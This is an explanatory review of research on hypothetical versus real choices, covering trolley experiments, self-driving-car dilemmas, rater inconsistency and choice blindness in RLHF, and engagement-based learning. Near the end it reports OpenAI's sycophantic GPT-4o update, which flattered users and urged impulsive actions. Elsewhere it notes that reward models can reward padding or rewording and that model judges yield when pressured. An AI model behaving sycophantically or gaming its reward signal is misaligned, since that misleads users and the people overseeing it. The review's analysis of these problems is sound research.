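For gambles worth a few dollars, paid and hypothetical choices differ so little that a developer would usually do better to spend the money on more questions than on winnings. An older review of 74 experiments, which Brañas-Garza and colleagues cite, found that payment mattered for tasks in which effort improves performance, such as recalling facts or judging probabilities, but not for choosing between gambles.

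Effort may still matter if the vignettes are long or complicated. *Real incentives really matter* (Drobner, Goerg and Kopsacheilis, 2026) found that people worked only slightly harder for hypothetical pay than for no pay, and far less hard than for real pay, even when the imaginary sums were enormous. That could help explain why payment affected students and professional investors only on the price list, which has ten rows of changing probabilities.

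The gap between hypothetical and real choices is larger for gambles that could change someone's finances, and the best available evidence suggests that people will be more cautious than they say. An agent handling a lawsuit or a pension should therefore not treat a user's willingness to take a large hypothetical risk as permission to take a real one. The gap is larger still when people state what they would pay or give, and they usually say yes too readily. In those cases, what the user has actually paid is probably the better guide, provided they had a real alternative and understood what they were buying.

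## Do answers to moral vignettes predict moral conduct?

Choices about harming other people are harder to test than choices about money, because researchers can't endanger people to see whom others would save. Psychologists have mostly relied on moral vignettes, short invented stories in which every option harms someone. The best known is the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot proposed in 1967. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. Unlike a risk vignette, the story contains no probabilities, and everyone on the chosen track dies.

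Psychologists call pulling the lever the consequentialist choice, because it does the least harm. Refusing is the deontological choice, because it follows a rule against harming an innocent person. Researchers have used similar stories to ask how self-driving cars should behave when they can't avoid a crash.

### Five mice or one

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested whether people's answers to such stories predict what they do. Students in Belgium read ten trolley-style dilemmas and rated, from 1 to 5, how morally appropriate it would be to harm the few to save the many. One or two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one with five mice and the other with one. The experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed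 a button to send it to the single mouse. The students learned only afterwards that the machine never delivered a shock.

Another 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas and then read a description of the mouse experiment. Of these, 66% said they would press the button, whereas 84% of the students in the laboratory pressed it.

The ratings predicted the imagined choice but not the real one. Among students who only read about the mice, each extra point on the rating scale multiplied the odds of pressing by 2.14, which would raise a 66% chance of pressing to about 81%. Among students who faced the mice, each point multiplied the odds by 1.35, which would raise an 84% chance to about 88%, and a difference that small could easily have arisen by chance. Questionnaires about empathy, psychopathy and enjoyment of hard thinking also did not predict who pressed.

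The ratings did predict how students felt about the real decision. Each extra point was associated with 0.6 points less doubt and 0.7 points less discomfort on seven-point scales. Among students who pressed the button, each extra point was also associated with pressing it 1.4 seconds sooner.

### What the critics dispute

Several groups published criticisms. Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant link in one group and a non-significant link in another don't show that the two links differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets accepted this in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), but replied that 275 students were too few for such a test. They added that the laboratory group alone gave at least a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one in the hypothetical group.

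The published estimate is less precise than this suggests. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the multiplier in the laboratory group. That range includes both 1, which would mean no link, and the 2.14 from the hypothetical group, so the experiment did not find a link but did not rule one out.

Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, object that the experiment compared a judgment with an action. The students rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice someone in a story, but nobody asked them whether it was right to shock the single mouse. A student could think it wrong and press the button anyway. Most of the stories also involved more direct harm than the laboratory choice, and the victims were people. Bostyn and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. The same ratings predicted the imagined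 mouse choice, so the change from people to mice can't by itself explain why they failed to predict the real one.

Plunkett and Greene combined each student's ratings of the two options into one score and found a marginally significant link with the real choice. Bostyn and Roets reject the combined score, partly because it assumes the two sets of ratings are equally spread out, which they were not. Plunkett and Greene also argue that psychologists designed trolley problems to study how people think, for example why most people will pull a lever but not push a man off a bridge. Trolley problems can be useful for that purpose even if they predict poorly which individuals will act.

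Colman and colleagues also doubt that the students believed in the shocks. On average, the students said they had been 55% sure that no shocks would follow, though only 12 were certain. Leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results. Still, many of the others apparently saw the harms they were choosing between as uncertain, whereas the harms in the vignette were certain.

### Meals, medicine and lies

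Real stakes do not always make people more willing to sacrifice the few. In an earlier experiment that Colman and colleagues describe, people could click a switch to save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal, but one other child would lose a meal instead. More people said they would click than did. Bostyn and Roets reply that the researchers had donated the meals in the first place, and that the children would miss them weeks later on another continent, which is very different from hurting an animal in the same room.

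In *Ends versus Means*, Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2022) had participants decide whether to sacrifice one life to save three. Each life represented a €380 donation to a charity, enough to treat five tuberculosis patients in India and save one life on average. About a quarter of participants refused the sacrifice, whether the donations were real or hypothetical.

| Who would be harmed, and how | Said they would sacrifice the few | Did so |
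|---|---|---|
| Mice, by a painful shock | 66% | 84% |
| Ugandan children, by losing a meal (British participants) | 91% | 80% |
| Ugandan children, by losing a meal (Chinese participants) | 73% | 49% |
| Tuberculosis patients, by going untreated | about 75% | about 75% |

A developer could not correct answers to moral vignettes by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, because the errors vary in direction. Even if average answers match average conduct, a person's answers may not predict what that person does. The 593 people who completed the tuberculosis experiment also played 11 other games, and their trolley choices predicted almost none of their behavior in those games.

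Four of those games started from a choice between sending €15 to a charity for children with cancer and giving €2 to another participant. When nothing else was involved, 93% chose the charity. Bénabou and colleagues then made the donation depend on something objectionable, such as lying to another participant, paying a bribe or making a repugnant statement. Depending on the game, between 20% and 44% of people chose principle over results by refusing. Their trolley choices correlated at 0.16 with their choices in the lying game and at no more than 0.05 with their choices in any other game.

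These choices all had real consequences, so the weak correlations can't be due to hypothetical bias. People's generosity with their own money was much more consistent from game to game, but they apparently have no general tendency to put results ahead of rules, or at least none that these games could detect. An AI that learned from a trolley vignette that its user would sacrifice one person to save five would therefore have little basis for guessing whether the user would want it to lie for a good cause.

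### Painful shocks to people

*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest laboratory test with human victims. Across two experiments, 794 participants answered a set of traditional moral dilemmas. Two weeks later, each met three volunteers with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the volunteers would receive a real shock, painful but safe, unless the participant walked up to the third and pressed a button on that person's shoulder, which redirected the shock to them.

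This time the hypothetical answers did help predict what people did. The researchers describe the prediction as moderate, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. The volunteers' sex and how close the participant was to them made no significant difference.

After watching the shocks, each participant faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mainly to share the pain more evenly among the volunteers. Bostyn reports that the first decision did not help predict the second, which is compatible with two thirds of people making the same choice twice. If 80% of people chose the more popular option each time and the two decisions were unrelated, 32% (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) would switch.

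Together, the mouse and human experiments support a weak link between hypothetical answers and conduct. The human experiment is evidence of a link, and the mouse experiment was too imprecise to rule out a weak one. Conduct is hard to predict partly because it depends on details that trolley stories leave out. In the second round, the participants knew who had already suffered. Some also thought that pain was easier to bear in company, or did not want to be responsible for choosing the victim. Even a perfect record of someone's first real decision would not have included these considerations.

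*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) also found a link, over a much longer period. Dickinson recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley problems four or five years earlier and gave them a new version with other participants' $1 bonuses on the tracks in place of people. Those who had always chosen the smaller loss of life in the earlier study were 13 percentage points more likely than the others to always choose the smaller loss of money.

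However, half of the scenarios behind this figure had an empty track, so one option harmed nobody. Choosing the harmful option there suggests carelessness or spite more than a moral principle. When Dickinson counted only scenarios with bonuses on both tracks, the difference fell to 7 points and was not significant by the usual two-sided test. People who scored well on a cognitive reflection test, which rewards checking an intuitive but wrong answer, were also more likely to choose the smaller loss consistently.

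### Forty million answers for machines

The best-known attempt to collect moral judgments for machines is the Moral Machine, a website whose results Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors saw simple drawings of a self-driving car about to kill one of two groups, and decided whether it should stay on course or swerve. The groups differed in size, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they were people or pets. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) reports that the site collected 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and regions.

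People most strongly wanted the car to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to favour people who were obeying the law, people of higher status, the physically fit and women.

In the drawings, it was certain who was in front of the car and who would die. Awad and colleagues acknowledged that this certainty was technologically unrealistic but considered it necessary to keep the project manageable. A real car might have to act on a 70% chance that a shape is a child and a 10% chance of hitting it. A preference for saving children doesn't determine how much extra risk to an adult would be acceptable in that case.

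Visitors also had no way to say that the car should ignore such differences. In 2020, Bigman and Gray offered that option and found that people preferred cars to ignore characteristics such as age and sex. A forced choice can hide this preference. Suppose 60 of 100 people want the car to ignore age, 35 want it to spare the child, and 5 want it to spare the older person. If the 60 have to choose, perhaps 40 will pick the child and 20 the older person. The results will then show a 75 to 25 majority for sparing the child, although most people wanted the car to ignore age.

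A car told to ignore age still needs a rule for choosing what to do. Paulo and colleagues distinguish impartiality, which only rules out certain reasons for choosing, from the rule used to make the choice. The car could choose at random, alternate between swerving and not swerving, or always stay on course. When they offered people these rules in dilemmas about age, sex and social status, impartiality was again the main preference, and staying on course was the most attractive way to achieve it.

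If a car is heading for a mother and her child and could swerve to save either one, but not both, staying on course would kill them both. People who like the rule of staying on course when one person will die either way might not want the car to follow it here, so a developer would have to ask about such cases separately.

### Where should the car drive?

Most driving involves small risks rather than certain deaths. A car that moves away from a cyclist may move closer to a lorry, which shifts risk from one person to another even if nobody programmed the car to weigh lives. Krügel and Uhl (2022) turned this into a vignette in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*. They showed 1,807 people in Germany a picture of a self-driving car travelling between two other road users and asked each person to drag the car to one of 99 positions between them.

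Participants read that a collision was very unlikely, but that moving the car closer to either vehicle made a collision with that vehicle more likely. Any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position minimised the total chance of a collision, but not necessarily the expected number of deaths.

Suppose an empty self-driving car is driving between two other cars, with five people in the car on its left and one in the car on its right. If it stays in the middle, it hits each car twice in every million trips. If it moves to the right, it hits the left car once and the right car four times.

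| Position | Collisions per million trips | Deaths per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 2 + 2 = 4 | (2 × 5) + (2 × 1) = 12 |
| Further right | 1 + 4 = 5 | (1 × 5) + (4 × 1) = 9 |

People positioned the empty car almost exactly in the middle when there was one person on each side. When the numbers were unequal, they moved it towards the vehicle with fewer people, so they were not simply trying to avoid collisions. But Krügel and Uhl's estimates imply a modest shift of about nine of the 99 steps when the numbers changed from one person on each side to five against one.

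The results were very similar when people imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, even though leaving the middle increased their own chance of dying. In the example, a passenger's risk would rise from four in a million to five. In earlier surveys about unavoidable crashes, people wanted their own car to protect them whatever the consequences. Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic about risks than about certain harms. But the extra risk was tiny and imaginary, and people often overstate their generosity when they don't have to give anything up.

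The participants also answered a standard risk question about money. On average they would pay €12.86 for an even chance of winning €100, which is very cautious, but their answers did not predict where they put the car. One question is a noisy measure, so the survey could have missed a weak link. Even so, a developer should not assume that someone's caution with their own money shows how they want a machine to share out danger among other people.

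Putting probabilities back into the vignette made it harder to understand. Only 44% of the 4,104 people who started the survey answered both comprehension questions correctly and could take part, so the results may not represent Germans in general. Those who passed seemed to understand the task. When Krügel and Uhl later asked 51 of them where a collision was least likely, these participants put the car in the middle on average.

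How researchers depict a scene can also affect the answers. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, compared black-and-white schematic drawings and colour 3D animations of the same traffic scenarios. People rated how relevant various considerations were to what the car should do. Those who watched animations gave more weight to physical damage and people's vulnerability, and less to preserving the car. They also agreed more about whether the list of considerations was complete.

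The animations added movement, depth, colour and background detail all at once, so Gros and colleagues can't tell which of these mattered. It is also unclear which format gives better answers. An animation may help people notice a danger they would overlook in a drawing, or it may stir up emotions that distort their judgment.

### Predicting conduct and learning what people think is right

A developer might use moral vignettes to predict what people will do. For instance, a self-driving car needs to anticipate whether a human driver will swerve. The laboratory experiments suggest that vignettes are a poor basis for such predictions, at least about individuals. Records of real driving would be more direct evidence.

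A developer might instead want to learn what people think is right, but conduct is not a reliable test of that. Similarly, leaving a seat belt unfastened doesn't show that someone cares little about dying. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations* reports that the students who sent the shock to the single mouse often seemed apologetic afterwards. They may not have thought that pressing the button was right.

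Participants in the Moral Machine and the animation study said what a car should do, not what they would do themselves. So the weak link between people's answers and their own conduct doesn't show that a car should ignore those answers. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019), in another response to the mouse experiment, point out that few people ever face a trolley-like decision but many judge those who do. A carmaker has a similar reason to care about public judgments, even if they are a poor guide to how the public drives.

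Real situations can change people's judgments as well as their actions. Colman and colleagues describe an experiment in which the victims were quiz contestants who could lose their winnings. People who saw the dilemma happen judged it differently from people who read about it. Colman and colleagues also cite research on the "hot-cold empathy gap", in which calm people fail to appreciate how strong emotions will affect their preferences. A developer would have to decide which judgment should count, because people may overlook how bad an outcome is when they are calm and may be swayed too much by panic when they are on the spot.

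Vignettes can also misrepresent what people think is right for reasons that have nothing to do with conduct. If a forced choice has no option to ignore age, someone who wants the car to ignore it can be recorded as preferring to save the young. The volunteers who changed their verdicts about kidney patients within two weeks will never allocate a kidney, but the changes make their answers uncertain evidence of their moral views. To find out whether an answer reflects someone's considered view, a developer could show them the missing options and the likely consequences, then ask whether they still stand by their answer.

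## What do these distortions do to the data that train language models?

A risk vignette summarizes outcomes, but a rater who compares two AI responses for RLHF reads the responses themselves and has to guess what would happen to someone who followed each one. The rater also usually judges on behalf of a stranger. Comparing responses can still be much easier than judging a vignette. If one response answers the question and the other doesn't, nearly everyone will pick the same one, however the developer words the instructions.

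Rating is more like answering a vignette when reasonable raters could disagree. In both tasks, people have nothing at stake, have to answer even without having a view, and may react to the wording. The University of Stirling's *AI-megeddon*, which treats human feedback as a kind of survey, reports that stated preferences in economists' surveys generally change when researchers alter superficial details of a question, but change too little when they alter the substance.

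### Pooling two wordings

In the disease problem, 72% of one group chose the sure programme under the "saved" wording, and 22% of another group chose it under the "die" wording. The table shows what a Bradley–Terry model that ignores the wording would learn from different mixtures of the two groups' answers. In this model, the difference between two options' scores is the log-odds of choosing the first over the second, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing the first.

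| Answers in the dataset | Chose the sure programme | Learned difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Only "saved" | 72% | +0.94 |
| Nine "saved" for each "die" | 67% | +0.71 |
| Equal numbers | 47% | −0.12 |
| Nine "die" for each "saved" | 27% | −0.99 |
| Only "die" | 22% | −1.27 |

A model trained on equal numbers of answers to each wording learns that people are nearly indifferent, although neither group was. Its prediction of 47% is wrong by 25 percentage points for each wording. The sign of the learned preference depends on the mixture and changes when the "saved" wording makes up 56% of the data. A developer whose raters happened to see mostly one wording would therefore train a risk-averse or risk-seeking model by accident.

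Collecting more answers would make the mistake harder to notice. With about 300 answers, a difference of −0.12 could be due to sampling error. With 30,000, the standard error falls to about 0.01, and the developer would be very confident that people slightly prefer the gamble.

A reward model built from a language model takes the whole text as input, so it can learn +0.94 for one wording and −1.27 for the other. This avoids the false average but reproduces the framing effect: the reward model will score the same sure programme differently depending on how it is described. A language model trained with this reward model could then raise its score by rewording its advice without improving it.

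### Similar prompts, different scores

In most preference datasets, no rater answers the same question twice, so nobody can check the data for such effects. Two datasets allow a partial check. In PRISM, about 1,400 people held conversations with 21 language models in late 2023 and scored the responses from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored 150 requests to an AI from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). These raters saw the requests without any responses, so their scores resemble safety labels more than ordinary RLHF comparisons.

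Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used both datasets to argue that developers should check whether raters' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They compared pairs of similar prompts scored by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

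Both figures probably overstate the problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had practically identical responses. People who score two different responses differently aren't contradicting themselves. In PluriHarms, more than half of the pairs contained requests that differed in substance, such as one about gaining the trust of children under 12 and one about gaining the trust of teenagers.

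Three pairs of PluriHarms requests provide a better test, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the requests in each pair differed only in wording. Across these pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

| Subject of the request | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
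| How to find security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

For the app, people's inconsistencies went in both directions and almost cancelled out, so a model trained on the average of many raters would be little affected. For the reactor, the wording moved the average by 15 points, and one rater gave the two requests 100 and 0. Recruiting more raters would not remove the difference between the averages.

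However, one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and the decision about the reactor requests is debatable. One mentions ignoring alarms, while the other mentions maximising power output, which a reasonable reader may find less reckless. Because there are only three pairs, the overall figure of 16.7% also depends heavily on which requests happened to be in the dataset.

### Four explanations for an inconsistent rater

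To find out why people contradict themselves, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. They sorted the cases into four types and proposed a different remedy for each.

| Type | Explanation | Cases | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but answers anyway | 25 | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude the answer or give it less weight |
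| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgment from whatever stands out at the time | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way, and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the response or misunderstands the task | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
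| Genuine but unsettled preference | The person has a real view that is not yet firm | 1 | A response agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The distinction is useful because the remedies conflict. Averaging makes sense for someone with a weak preference, but averaging three scores for a greeting produces a meaningless number. The counts are much less useful. Ghafouri and colleagues chose these cases because they were inconsistent, so the counts can't show how common each type is among ratings in general. The researchers also classified the cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They thought this implausible for greetings and thanks, and they classified all 18 of those cases as non-attitudes.

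The scores for greetings may also have varied because people judged each response relative to the alternatives. PRISM participants scored up to four responses to their opening prompt together, and a plain greeting may look good beside a broken response but dull beside a warmer one. Scores given this way could vary widely even if people's preferences were stable.

Some problems don't make a rater's answers inconsistent from one week to the next. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a developer who sees them disagree may build a personalised model for each, when it would be better to write a clearer question.

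### What happens when developers remove inconsistent raters?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict (harmful or not) on 18.6% of PluriHarms requests. If so, many safety labels would depend on which raters are kept. But they use a different measure of inconsistency, and the result needs careful interpretation.

The measure compares how much a person's scores vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. A person whose scores vary less within themes counts as more consistent. But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests at many levels of harm. Suppose one rater scores five self-harm requests 20, 35, 50, 70 and 90, matching the severity of each request, and another scores all five 85 and harmless subjects near zero. The second rater will probably count as more consistent,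 although the first may have read more carefully.

This could also explain why the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. They may have reacted to alarming subjects, while the others judged case by case or were simply more permissive. A developer who removed the "inconsistent" half might be removing a point of view. (The overall average would rise by only about half of the 13 points, because it already includes both groups.)

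The 18.6% also seems to combine two comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and compared their majority verdicts with those of panels drawn from everyone. Of the 150 requests, the verdict changed for 17 (11%) when the panels came from the more consistent half of raters and for 11 (7%) when they came from the less consistent half. Together, these make almost exactly the reported figure. If so, filtering out the less consistent raters would change 11% of the verdicts. Even that may be high for an ordinary dataset, because Li and colleagues chose 64% of their requests from the middle of the harm scale, where a few raters can easily change the majority.

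Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even if a developer models each rater's noise separately, a single noise term can't distinguish a missing opinion from one that depends on the wording. They also argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the content. People's demographic and psychological traits didn't predict who was inconsistent, so developers can't solve the problem by recruiting a different group. To check for inconsistency, developers could ask raters to repeat 5% of their ratings, which would add about $250 to the cost of a $5,000 set.

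Nobody has yet shown that filtering or reweighting raters by these measures produces a better reward model, so the most important practical question remains open. It is also unclear how common the problems are in AI companies' datasets, where many comparisons may have an obvious winner.

### Would a rater notice a swapped answer?

Another way to test whether people have preferences is to change their answers and see whether they object. In 2005, psychologists showed people photos of two faces, asked them to choose the more attractive one, secretly handed them the other photo, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call choice blindness.

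Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the trick with 50 online raters. Each compared 20 pairs of responses from a public RLHF dataset from the AI company Anthropic. After some of the choices, a new page showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. For four pairs, the page showed the response that the rater had rejected. Raters failed to object to 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

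One rater chose an answer that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star by connecting the name with the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet. The rater praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate.

The raters' explanations suggest something more complicated than a lack of preferences. Wu used language models to sort the explanations by which response they fitted, then checked the results by hand.

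| What the rater wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fitted their original choice | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped response | 21.0% |
| Gave reasons too vague to fit either | 35.5% |

In more than a third of cases, raters missed the swap or kept quiet about it but still described what they had liked in the response they originally chose. They clearly defended the response they had rejected in only a fifth of cases. Nine raters who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have stayed silent out of politeness or because they assumed the website had made an error.

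The page also showed only one response, so raters had to spot a swap from memory. Someone can sincerely prefer one of two unfamiliar paragraphs and forget a minute later which was which. To find out whether the preferences were stable, Wu would have had to show people the same pairs again, which the paper leaves for future work. The raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels on 56% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This low agreement is a better reason than the missed swaps to suspect that many of these comparisons had no clear winner.

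The 91% figure suggests that developers can't rely on raters to catch mistakes by reviewing their own choices, and that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a considered preference. It is not an error rate for training labels, because ordinary RLHF doesn't swap anyone's answers.

Language models can also replace human raters as judges, but they have a related weakness. When Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the opposite response, nine almost always corrected the mistake. When Wu instead named their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, 13 gave way in a median of 91% of cases. These were mostly small or older models, and newer ones may be less easily swayed.

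### Why accuracy can hide bad labels

Reward models might perform visibly worse if raters often choose almost at random. Wu tested this by training reward models on Anthropic's 160,800 pairs after reversing a random share of the labels. The usual measure of quality is accuracy, which is how often the model scores the human-preferred response higher in a separate set of pairs.

For the smaller of two models, reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. But the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses had already halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong. The larger model's gap halved at about 33%.

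The log-odds show why accuracy falls so slowly. Suppose 80% of raters prefer response A to response B, which gives a score difference of 1.39. If 30% of the labels are reversed at random, the share favoring A falls to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%, and the score difference shrinks by about two thirds, to 0.49. The model still ranks A first, so its accuracy on this pair is unchanged.

A weaker signal matters when developers use the scores to improve a language model. Wu had a model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used the reward models trained on partly reversed labels to pick the best ones, and judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random response. With half the labels reversed, the picks showed no improvement, even though the scores from the reward model that chose them kept rising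 as it had more responses to choose from. Accuracy had fallen to chance in that case, so measuring it would have revealed the problem, but it would be less likely to reveal milder damage.

Wu found that reversing the 30% of pairs with the closest scores did much more damage than reversing the 30% with the widest gaps. People also tend to contradict themselves on close cases, as the repeated kidney comparisons showed. But Wu reversed every one of those close pairs, whereas raters with no preference would split roughly evenly on them, so the experiment probably exaggerates the harm such raters do.

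The reward models also relied more on response length as the labels got worse. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed.

### What people say matters and what they reward

Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated how important they considered seven qualities of an AI's responses, on a scale from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 90, factual accuracy 89, safety 81, and agreement with the person's own values 54. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared these stated priorities with the scores that 1,396 participants gave to 29,347 responses. Each participant scored several responses to the same prompt, so the researchers could see which features went with higher scores.

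The answer depended on how the researchers measured the qualities. They first used features of the text, such as the number of figures and names per 100 words as a sign of factual content. People who gave a quality higher priority did not, on average, reward the matching feature more. The researchers then used other participants' opinions of each language model. By this measure, people who cared more about a quality gave higher scores to models with a reputation for it, although the typical effect was under one point out of 100.

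Stated priorities therefore contain some information, but little about the concrete features that people reward. The survey did not ask about length, yet length had the strongest link with scores. A response one standard deviation longer than the alternatives scored 5.6 points higher. Participants also perceived longer responses as more factual. They may have been right, since most responses were short (a median of 57 words) and a longer one could contain more information. But a reward model trained on such scores could learn to favour padding.

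The safety results are the most relevant to attitudes to risk. Participants said safety was important, but responses with more warnings and caveats scored no higher than others. Participants also did not perceive the responses with more warnings as safer, so counting warnings may be a poor way to measure what they meant by safety. A developer who inferred from the scores that people say they want caution but don't reward it could therefore be wrong.

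More specific statements were more informative. Participants whose written comments asked for shorter responses gave length less weight in later conversations, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. Their priorities among the seven qualities did not reveal this. An AI assistant may similarly learn more from "don't book connections under an hour" than from a caution rating of 80 out of 100.

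Even so, personal information barely helped predict which response someone would score higher. A model trained on everyone's scores ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. The most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group raised it by 1.11. Chen and colleagues found evidence that people differ in stable ways, for example in how much they like long responses. But the typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate one person's tastes reliably.

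### Learning from clicks and replies

Since ratings have many weaknesses, developers might prefer to learn from what people do. Social media companies have tried this on a large scale. Their algorithms rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and reading time, which in effect treats engagement as a revealed preference for similar posts.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether people want what this method selects. In February 2023, they collected the top ten posts from Twitter's engagement-based ranking for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts that user followed. They mixed the posts together and asked the user, for each post, whether they wanted to see posts like it.

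People rated the posts the algorithm chose slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but rated the political ones lower (by 0.18). The posts it chose were also angrier and more hostile to political opponents. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking. A learner that treated time spent as approval would have inferred that people liked the political posts they told researchers they did not want.

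Following stated wishes has drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked posts for each person by that person's answers, the selection became less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility towards the person's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, and a platform with more posts might have found civil ones from the other side.

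Some kinds of behaviour seem to match people's values better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts matched badly, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study the promoted posts weakly matched Republicans' values.

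The posts people liked or reposted were in line with their stated values, but the posts they replied to were much less so. People often reply to a post because they object to it, and X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This could create a loop in which people who object to posts are shown more of them. Epstein and colleagues have not tested that explanation directly, and they recorded only about 65 replies.

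AI companies have run into a similar problem. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

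OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The ratings were probably not the only cause, since The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* describes several changes that acted together and a new memory feature that strengthened the effect. Some expert testers had raised concerns about the model's style, but OpenAI released the update because its standard evaluations and small user trials had gone well.

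Those trials had the same weakness as the buttons, because both measured people's immediate reactions to responses. Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant, and the assistant replies with an enthusiastic yes. The user may click thumbs-up that evening and lose the money a year later. Asking the user again after a year would capture the consequences, but also luck, because how a risk turns out doesn't always match how sensible it was to take.

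## Can a learner separate what people value from how they err?

Answers, ratings and clicks reflect both what people want and how they misjudge. If the misjudgments are regular, an AI might be able to model and correct for them. For example, if people treat a stated 5% chance as 12%, the AI could estimate what they would have said had they taken the 5% at face value. Health economists have worked on this idea for more than twenty years.

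### The standard gamble

Health services have to compare treatments as different as hip replacements and antidepressants. Many count a year in full health as 1, death as 0, and a year in poorer health as something in between. The total over a person's life is their number of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs).

The standard gamble is one way to place a condition such as chronic back pain on this scale. People imagine choosing between living with the pain for 20 years and taking a treatment that gives them 20 years of full health with probability p and otherwise kills them at once. The researcher varies p until the person finds the two options equally good. If this happens at p = 0.85, then according to expected utility theory, a year with back pain is worth 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85.

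This calculation assumes that the person is reluctant to gamble only because the pain is fairly mild. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, argue that part of the reluctance comes from probability weighting and loss aversion, which they treat as biases. They keep expected utility as the standard for good decisions and use prospect theory only to interpret the answers.

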